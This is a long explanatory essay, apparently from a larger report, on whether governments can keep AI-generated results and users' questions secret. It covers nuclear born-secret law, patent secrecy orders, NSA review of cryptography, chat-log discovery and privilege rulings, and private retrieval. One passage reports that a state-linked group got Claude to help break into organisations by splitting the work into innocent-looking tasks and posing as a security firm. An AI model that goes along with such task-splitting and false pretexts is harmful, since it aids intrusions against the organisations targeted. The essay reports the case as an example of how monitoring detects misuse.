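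Other people soon made the injunction pointless. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said in a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network, that the court order forbade him even to say whether the reporter's article was accurate. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

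In September a newspaper printed another letter, in which a private citizen named Charles Hansen disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret doctrine.

### Can a model's answer be born secret?

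Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an AI company could break the Atomic Energy Act if its model gave someone instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if the model had assembled them from public sources. They say that if the company runs the model on its own computers and can filter its answers, only the answers might be Restricted Data. But if it publishes the weights and people can extract a bomb design from them, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data.

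They also think a company would struggle to plead ignorance. Warren seemed to infer from the danger of the information that the magazine had reason to expect harm. Anthropic warned in 2024 that frontier models were getting closer to posing real nuclear risks, and a prosecutor could use a warning like that as evidence. That would unfortunately give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers they had noticed.

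On the born-secret reading, a correct answer about weapon design would be restricted as soon as the model generated it, and a company's query log could contain nuclear secrets that none of its staff had clearance to read. But Zhang and Henderson overstate the risk when they see a "high chance" that the company would be liable. They rely mainly on one trial judge's preliminary injunction, which an appeals court vacated and which does not bind other judges. The department's rules also call for a written determination by one of two officials, and a model can produce thousands of different answers in an afternoon. The government would have a much better case against a company that ignored a specific warning than against one that did not expect its model to produce such an answer.

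A company may need the government's help to tell whether its model has correctly worked out something dangerous. The department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets they see in open literature, because confirming a secret can do more damage than the original leak.

Anthropic got that help by agreement. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and the Energy Department's laboratories to build a filter that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested the filter on 300 invented prompts. The filter was 96% accurate, according to CDO Magazine. That is a good result for a test of this size, but real users ask far more harmless questions than dangerous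 ones, so even a small error rate could flag many innocent people.

Zhang and Henderson end by doubting that secrecy is the right tool. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, partly to show that the government should guard plutonium better. If AI lets many more people design weapons, controlling the material needed to build them will matter more than restricting what the AI may answer.

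### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any field of technology, but it depends on a patent application. It works like this:

1. An inventor applies for a US patent.
2. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence and other agencies.
3. If the head of an agency thinks publication would be "detrimental to national security", the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order. The Federal Register (2026) notice that describes this test leaves the commissioner no discretion.
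4. The office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention without permission. Breaking the order can bring two years in prison.
5. The order lasts a year, but an agency can have it renewed every year for as long as it thinks the national interest requires.

The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. Some orders allow some disclosure. The Federal Register (2025) describes three types: one mainly prevents unlawful exports, another requires the inventor to handle the material like any other classified information, and a third covers whatever the first two don't.

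The government imposed 356 new secrecy orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 45 in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The NSA sponsored two of them. Orders were still rare in 2024. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so about one in 1,700 led to an order.

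The video *Your patent sucks* gives the latest count as 6,543 secrecy orders in force. Most new orders cover inventions with some government connection. Private inventors received no orders in fiscal 2024 and 18 in 2025. These are known as "John Doe" orders.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, got one of these orders in 1978. The university had applied to patent an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the patent office told him he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle also received an order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests in the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

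An AI company can usually avoid this law by not applying for a patent. It can't patent a mathematical proof anyway, and it may prefer to keep a valuable method as a trade secret. But if it applies for a patent on, say, a chip or an encryption device that its model designed, the government could order it to keep the invention secret.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming cryptography symposium might break arms-export law. The writer gave only a home address but was later found to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). The society held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would support them legally, and the government took no action. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on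 Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own.

The NSA had serious reasons to worry about open research. Foreign governments might learn to make codes that it couldn't break, or discover that the codes they already used were weak. The agency also had to protect old American equipment, some of it dating from soon after the Second World War, and was working on devices meant to last until 2030. But companies needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also weaken national security.

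Research funding gave the agency some influence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, had agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA while keeping the final decision. In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. It believed that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for money instead.

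NSF funded Adleman in December on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and give NSF up to 60 days to review them before he published. If officials classified the results, he had to help them collect his notes. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT negotiated different terms, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

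Meanwhile a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer looked for a general solution. It rejected making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, partly because its members had no clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would promptly suggest changes, cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and would still be free to publish afterward.

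Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the voluntary system and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with both authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out, since authors could send a breakthrough to a journal and to the censors on the same day.

The system faded as the field grew and more of its researchers worked for companies. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at the company. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. Merkle's designs appeared at a conference the following year. By then the main dispute was over export licences for encryption software.

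Wallerstein thought the system had suited cryptography because the NSA understood the subject and the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. A handful of AI companies might be even easier to deal with than a few dozen professors, but the number of papers would be much harder to manage, since OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a single day. The agency would probably have to limit its review to a short list of topics agreed on with the companies beforehand. The reported request for a small cryptography team that works closely with the NSA is a step in that direction.

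### Classify it or leave it open

Wallerstein's history is an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The panel, led by the physicist Dale Corson, agreed that the Soviets had acquired a great deal, but found that very little of it came from open research. It recommended leaving almost all university work unrestricted and classifying the small part that clearly needed protection. For a narrow range of borderline work, it suggested giving the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, while the university kept the right to publish.

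President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over federally funded work of this kind at a university or laboratory, the directive calls for classifying it. Officials are not supposed to restrict the research without classifying it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks revived interest in restricting research.

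The rule has an exception for restrictions in other statutes. In 2008 a jury convicted John Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of breaking arms-export law by sharing data from an Air Force drone project with graduate students from China and Iran. NSDD-189 did not protect him because he was working on military technology under an export-controlled contract.

The directive gives an AI company little protection either. It covers federally funded research and expressly distinguishes fundamental research from the proprietary research that companies keep to themselves. An unpublished result from an internal model at OpenAI falls outside it on both counts, so the directive neither gives the government power over that result nor protects the company from the government's other powers.

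### The bird flu papers

A case in biology tested this policy in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

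The government did not classify the work. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, though it could not force them to. The journals were willing to consider this if health researchers who needed the details could still get them, but nobody managed to set up a system for deciding who qualified.

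A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the US board considered revised versions and new information about the risks and benefits. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both had appeared in full by the end of June. Supporters of publication argued that the details would help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents thought few laboratories needed the details for this purpose, and that no one could take the information back once it was published.

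The Dutch government did have a compulsory power, and used it. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, because the know-how in it could help someone make a weapon. He applied under protest and received one in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015. As with *The Progressive*, the dispute ended without settling the main legal question, which here was whether a scientific paper needs an export licence.

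The US responded with conditions on funding. A March 2012 policy required agencies to check the work they funded for risky experiments with 15 dangerous agents, such as H5N1. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It requires researchers and their institutions to identify risky work before they start, and to agree with the funding agency on how to limit the risks, including those of publishing the results.

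The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Anyone who breaks the new terms can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Trump also asked for a plan covering research without federal money, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. If an AI company used its own money to have a model redesign a virus, the funding terms would not cover the results.

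### Stopping publication in advance

The Constitution limits all of these powers when the government uses them to stop speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that such prior restraints are almost always unconstitutional, but allowed exceptions such as an order against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Two justices in the majority would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Warren thought the hydrogen-bomb article met this test. He noted that the Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, and that Congress had passed a law specifically about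 nuclear data. But he said he would have granted the injunction even without that law, which would extend his reasoning to any sufficiently dangerous subject.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025) expect that if Congress let the government classify AI research in the same way, courts would treat any attempt to enforce the secrecy as a prior restraint and would demand hard evidence of danger. When they wrote, in September 2025, nobody had shown that AI could cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

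A method for breaking widely used encryption would give the government better evidence of harm than a general fear of AI. A company's lawyers would reply that the NSA said the 2026 discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The government could answer that this was true only while the methods stayed secret. It would still have to show that publication would directly cause the harm, even though an attacker would need time, skill and perhaps a lot of computing power to use the method.

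Courts are a little more willing to accept licensing systems. Mark and Scher list the safeguards courts expect when people need official permission to speak: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, was one of the programmers who fought the encryption export rules in the 1990s. He objected to needing a licence to publish his program Snuffle. The courts that heard his case sided with him, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

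Secrecy orders on private inventors look hard to justify by these standards, since an agency head's opinion is enough to impose one and the first appeal goes to another official. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect. The best defence is that the inventor asked the government for a monopoly and accepted its conditions. That would justify refusing the patent, but it is a poor reason to threaten the inventor with prison for describing their own work.

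### Which powers reach an AI company?

An AI company may have an unpublished result that it found with its own money and staff. These are the government's main options:

| Power | When it applies | Can the company avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The result concerns nuclear weapons or special nuclear material | No |
| Court injunction | The government proves direct, immediate and irreparable harm | No |
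| Export controls | The company gives controlled technology to foreigners | Partly, since the rules generally exempt technology that anyone can read |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The company applies for a patent | Yes, by not applying |
| Ordinary classification | The government owns or controls the result, or someone produced it for the government | Usually, by working without a government contract |
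| Funding conditions | The company takes federal research money | Yes, by refusing the money |
| Voluntary review or a request to pause | The company agrees | Yes, in law |

The government could probably stop a company from publishing a new weapon design. No statute clearly lets it do the same for a method of redesigning a virus or breaking RSA, so it would have to persuade a judge. An injunction would also bind only the company and people working with it. If another laboratory found and published the same method a month later, the injunction would no longer keep it secret, as happened in the case of *The Progressive*.

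This helps explain why the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause instead of ordering them to. A request is quicker, and it doesn't risk a court ruling that the government lacks the power. The companies also have good reason to agree, because they don't want to be responsible for a disaster. But their consent isn't entirely free when the same government can restrict exports of their models, as it did to Anthropic in June.

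A government can also restrict publication through an agreement. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from the book, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. An AI company that signs a similar agreement in exchange for secret briefings or help testing its models could give the government a power over its results that no statute provides.

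## May a question be kept private?

Most people who consult an AI worry that a stranger will read what they asked, whereas laws on secret knowledge protect answers that a government considers dangerous. A question can be a secret even when its answer is in any textbook. Someone who asks how a particular HIV drug mixes with alcohol has probably revealed a diagnosis. An executive who asks whether a payment to a customs officer counts as a bribe has revealed a legal problem. A question about merging with a named rival reveals a business plan, much as the spy agency's query about the file-transfer program would reveal its target.

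Removing names from questions protects the people who asked them less than people expect. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters at the New York Times worked out from the searches that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. A conversation with an AI usually contains more than a search does, because people explain their circumstances and paste in documents.

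### Why companies keep logs

AI companies keep query logs to catch misuse, to improve their models and to let users return to old conversations. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company removes deleted ChatGPT chats from its systems within 30 days, and that consumers can choose whether their chats are used to improve ChatGPT. Some business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their questions or answers. The 30-day limit doesn't cover data that the law requires OpenAI to keep, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to keep deleted chats.

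### The New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

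OpenAI and the news outlets agreed in October to end the company's duty to preserve chats marked for deletion on or after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). So an American who deleted a chat about a divorce that June could not count on OpenAI erasing it. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep.

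The publishers also wanted to read the logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers. OpenAI proposed searching the chats itself and producing only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

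OpenAI had compared the chats to wiretapped phone calls. Stein replied that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, whereas people on a tapped line don't know they are being recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* lists the safeguards Stein thought sufficient: the sample was a small part of the billions of logs available, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited who could see the sample.

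Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can use ChatGPT without disclosing the question to OpenAI. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about mobile phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required police to get a warrant for records of a phone's past locations. But that case concerned police searches, and judges in civil cases often order companies to produce customers' records. The AOL episode is a better reason to doubt the safeguards. A random sample of separate chats makes it harder to connect one person's questions than AOL's numbered lists did, but a single long chat can identify someone.

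In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to prevent the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order.

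OpenAI now relies on the sample it fought to withhold. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. This supports Wang's decision, because a search for chats that mentioned the publishers could not have produced a believable rate. But lawyers also obtained millions of irrelevant conversations to count a couple of dozen relevant ones. The sanctions the publishers want could stop OpenAI from using the sample at all, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

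### Is a chat with an AI privileged?

A privilege lets someone keep a communication out of court even when it is relevant. The best-known privilege covers what clients tell their lawyers. In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who knew he was the target of a fraud investigation, used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence, and later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

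Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. The chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and showing them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. For similar reasons, Rakoff rejected a separate protection for "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. He thought the ruling might have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude, since the AI might then count as the lawyer's agent.

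The part of Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies is the most open to challenge. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in some circumstances, yet an email to a lawyer can still be privileged. Rakoff could answer that an email has a lawyer at the other end, but then privilege would depend mostly on the lawyer and little on the privacy policy. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* notes that he did not address what would happen if a user opted out of training.

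A jury convicted Heppner in May. His October sentencing was postponed without a new date after he changed lawyers, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

Other trial courts have been more protective of people who represent themselves. National Law Review's *When AI Becomes the Third Party* describes three such cases from 2026. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT conversations as work product, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that using it doesn't hand material to an opponent. A Colorado court agreed in *Morgan v. V2X*, but made the plaintiff name the AI tools he had used. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court quashed a subpoena that would have made OpenAI turn over a defendant's questions and answers.

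Oddly, someone with no lawyer may therefore get more protection for an AI chat than someone with several lawyers. The courts reason that people who represent themselves act as both lawyer and party.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Federal courts can create new privileges, and the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The Court reasoned that patients who feared exposure would not speak frankly, so much of the evidence would never exist without a privilege.

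That reasoning fits AI less well, because people already confide in it without a privilege. Rakoff cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform every week. They may not know that a court can read what they write, but they will learn this from rulings like his. He also quotes the law professor Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* argues that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship. For lawyers, that relationship is between a client and a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

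A broad privilege would also help the companies. OpenAI could have cited its users' privilege to avoid giving the publishers evidence about its own product. A narrower privilege could cover people seeking legal or medical help, belong to the user alone, and exclude anyone asking for help to commit a crime. So far, courts have neither expanded nor narrowed the old protections, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*.

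### Police demands

A privilege wouldn't stop a company from reading its own logs, and it usually wouldn't stop police from getting a user's name. OpenAI counts three kinds of government request. Content requests are for conversations, non-content requests are for details such as who owns an account, and emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious injury.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
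|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and the third from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months but are still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests.

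Police usually have a suspect and want that person's chats, but they can also work backwards from a question to the person who asked it. In one US investigation, a suspected administrator of a child-abuse site mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The Department of Homeland Security used these prompts to demand the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations. heise online's *Precedent* calls this the first documented "reverse" request for AI prompts.

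If police demand the identity of everyone who asked an AI a very unusual question, they will probably get one account. But a demand for everyone who asked how to get an abortion in Texas would expose thousands of people whom police had no reason to suspect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that a warrant must describe what police are looking for and that AI companies should resist bulk demands. The law on this is unsettled. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use evidence from a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for an address where an arson attack killed five people. The court allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, and did not approve such warrants in general.

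### Officials' questions

A minister who consults an AI on public business has a weaker claim to privacy, because voters have an interest in who or what advises the government. In January 2025 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker read that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT. Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused a request for his full history on 11 February, according to its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Another request, made the same day, asked only for what he had typed as a minister. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that the department released this material a month later.

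City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* contrasts the release of these questions with ministers' web searches, which had stayed private on the ground that a search produces no new information. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *New Scientist changed the UK’s freedom of information laws in 2025*, calls the release a precedent. It is one only in a loose sense, since one department's decision to answer a request doesn't bind the others. In April, Kyle's department withheld staff emails about Stokel-Walker's story, including what officials said about his questions.

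Reporters have had similar success with local governments in the US. In 2025 the journalist Nate Sanford used Washington State's public-records law to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Federal records may be harder to get, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and doesn't apply to Congress.

Kyle's questions show the drawback of releasing everything. A minister who doesn't know what antimatter is should look it up, but a minister who expects the question to appear in the newspaper may not ask it, or may ask it on a personal phone. A government could reasonably withhold requests for definitions and release questions that informed a decision once it has made that decision. This works only if the logs survive, so officials shouldn't be free to delete them or to use accounts that don't keep them.

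### Hiding a question from the company

Zero retention is the simplest technical protection. It keeps old questions from courts, police and thieves because the company stores nothing they could take. The customer still has to trust the company, whose computers must process each question to answer it. Zero retention also does not protect copies kept elsewhere. The FBI got Heppner's documents from his own property, so it would have found them even if Anthropic had kept no log.

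Secure hardware reduces how much the user must trust the company. Before sending a question, the user's device checks a signed statement from the server's processor about which software it is running. The device encrypts the question so that only an isolated part of that processor can read it. If outsiders have inspected the software and found that it stores nothing, the user has good evidence that the company can't read the question. Apple has used a version of this, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. But someone with physical access to the server, such as the company that runs it or a government that can compel that company, may be able to get around this protection. In 2025 researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, in an attack they called TEE.fail.

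With encrypted computation, the server works on the question without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. This would protect the question even from a dishonest company, but it is often thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. That delay may be tolerable for a small model that sorts medical images, but it is a serious obstacle for a frontier model, which does many billions of calculations for each word.

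A company can also have software read the questions and show its staff only the general patterns. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and the system discards groups that are too small before analysts see them. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam. It would be much worse at finding a single person planning a poisoning, because discarding small groups to protect individuals also removes rare cases.

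### Asking two servers

A user can keep one kind of question, a database lookup, completely private from each server. In 1995 Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan showed how to fetch an item without revealing which item it was. Their method, private information retrieval, needs two servers that hold the same data and don't share the queries they receive.

Suppose the data are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the user wants item 3. The parity of a group of items is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number.

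1. The user tosses a coin for each of the four items and lists those that come up heads. Say these are items 1 and 4.
2. The user asks server A for the parity of items 1 and 4. Both are 1, so the reply is 0.
3. The user changes the list only at the wanted item, adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is there. This gives items 1, 3 and 4.
4. The user asks server B for the parity of items 1, 3 and 4. All three are 1, so the reply is 1.
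5. The lists differ only by item 3, so any difference between the replies comes from that item. The replies are 0 and 1, so item 3 is 1.

Server A sees only the result of coin tosses. Server B sees the list 1, 3, 4, which would fit any wanted item:

| If the user had wanted | Server A's list would have been |
|---|---|
| Item 1 | 3, 4 |
| Item 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Item 3 | 1, 4 |
| Item 4 | 1, 3 |

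Four coin tosses produce each of these lists with the same probability, one in 16, so server B has no evidence favouring any row. If the servers compared lists, they would see that only item 3 differed. Privacy also requires more computing, since each server must add up about half the database for every request.

The method works because the answers already exist in a numbered list and the user knows which number to ask for. An AI model has no such list for every possible question, so it has to calculate an answer from the question's content.

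Splitting the content between two servers doesn't solve this, because the servers' results can't always be added together to get the right answer, as they can with parities. Suppose part of a question is the number 5, which the user splits into 2 and 3. If the servers double their numbers, they return 4 and 6, which correctly add up to 10. If they square them, they return 4 and 9, which add up to 13 instead of 25. Models use many steps that fail in this way. Cryptographers can repair each one by having the servers exchange masked messages, but the traffic is enormous for a large model. Both servers would also have to help run the model, so a company would need a partner that it trusted with its technology and that users trusted not to collude.

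Private retrieval could still protect people looking up published answers. A hospital could check whether its file-transfer program is on a list of vulnerable software without telling the list's owners which program it runs.

### Anonymous users and misuse

A model can refuse a dangerous request that nobody else can see, because the refusal happens inside the model. But a company that can't see or keep questions loses the ability to notice patterns across them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time, and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. A filter that checked each question separately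 and kept no record would have had little chance of detecting the operation.

Companies also find far more cases through their own monitoring than governments ask them about. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house, about 160 times the number of government requests it received for user data. Many of those reports may concern uploaded pictures that software can recognise immediately, so the figure isn't evidence that companies need to keep long-term logs.

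Such reports are biased because a company can describe only the misuse it caught. Companies also seldom disclose how many innocent people's conversations their staff read in the process. The reports do support linking one user's questions over time, which doesn't require knowing who the user is. Anthropic could have banned the attackers' accounts without knowing their real names.

A company could therefore give each customer a lasting pseudonym. Existing cryptographic credentials can prove that a person has passed an identity check and holds only one account, without revealing who the person is. The company could still spot a suspicious series of questions and ban the account permanently. It couldn't tell police who held the account, which is a strong reason to keep ordinary identity checks for the most dangerous tools. A pseudonym also wouldn't protect users like Thelma Arnold, who identify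 themselves by what they ask, unless the company deleted questions quickly.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer leave no log with any company, but the best of these models are some months behind the frontier. Logs are therefore most useful against criminals who need the strongest models or who haven't thought about being watched. A weaker model can often answer a patient's embarrassing question, but few patients own the hardware to run one or know how to set it up.

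## How are secret national-security questions overseen?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces now ask frontier models classified questions. They keep the questions secret because a target who read them could escape or retaliate, but secrecy also hides mistakes and abuse from the public. Oversight therefore falls to people with clearances, mainly government lawyers, inspectors, judges who sit in secret and a few members of Congress. Governments have overseen other secret sources this way for decades, with mixed results.

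### Models on classified networks

An analyst can't paste a top-secret document into the public version of ChatGPT. Agencies typically run their own copies of models on secure servers disconnected from the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The agency then holds the query log, and the AI company can't monitor queries for misuse as it does with other customers.

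Companies also adapt the models. The public version of Claude might reject documents with classified markings, so Anthropic adjusted a version called Claude Gov, announced in June 2025, to accept them. Claude Gov is better at the languages and dialects that agencies need.

By mid-2025 every American intelligence agency was using models like these, mostly as chatbots to work through secret data. A British source said everyone in Britain's intelligence services had access to a model cleared for top-secret work. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to experiment with agents. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned that agents write their own prompts as they work, so their errors can compound.

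Use has grown since then. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff commercial models for unclassified work. In 2026 the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos to attack its own networks and find their weak points. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that the model got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that a US official later said Warner had misunderstood and that this was an authorised security test. That leaves open how well the attack went, since an authorised test can also succeed within hours.

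The NSA's testers had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 to comply with the export directive, which was meant to keep the model from foreigners. Parts of the NSA also lost access, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down in February 2026, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain as a security risk. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply models for classified work. Its contract allows all lawful purposes but restates existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous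 weapons.

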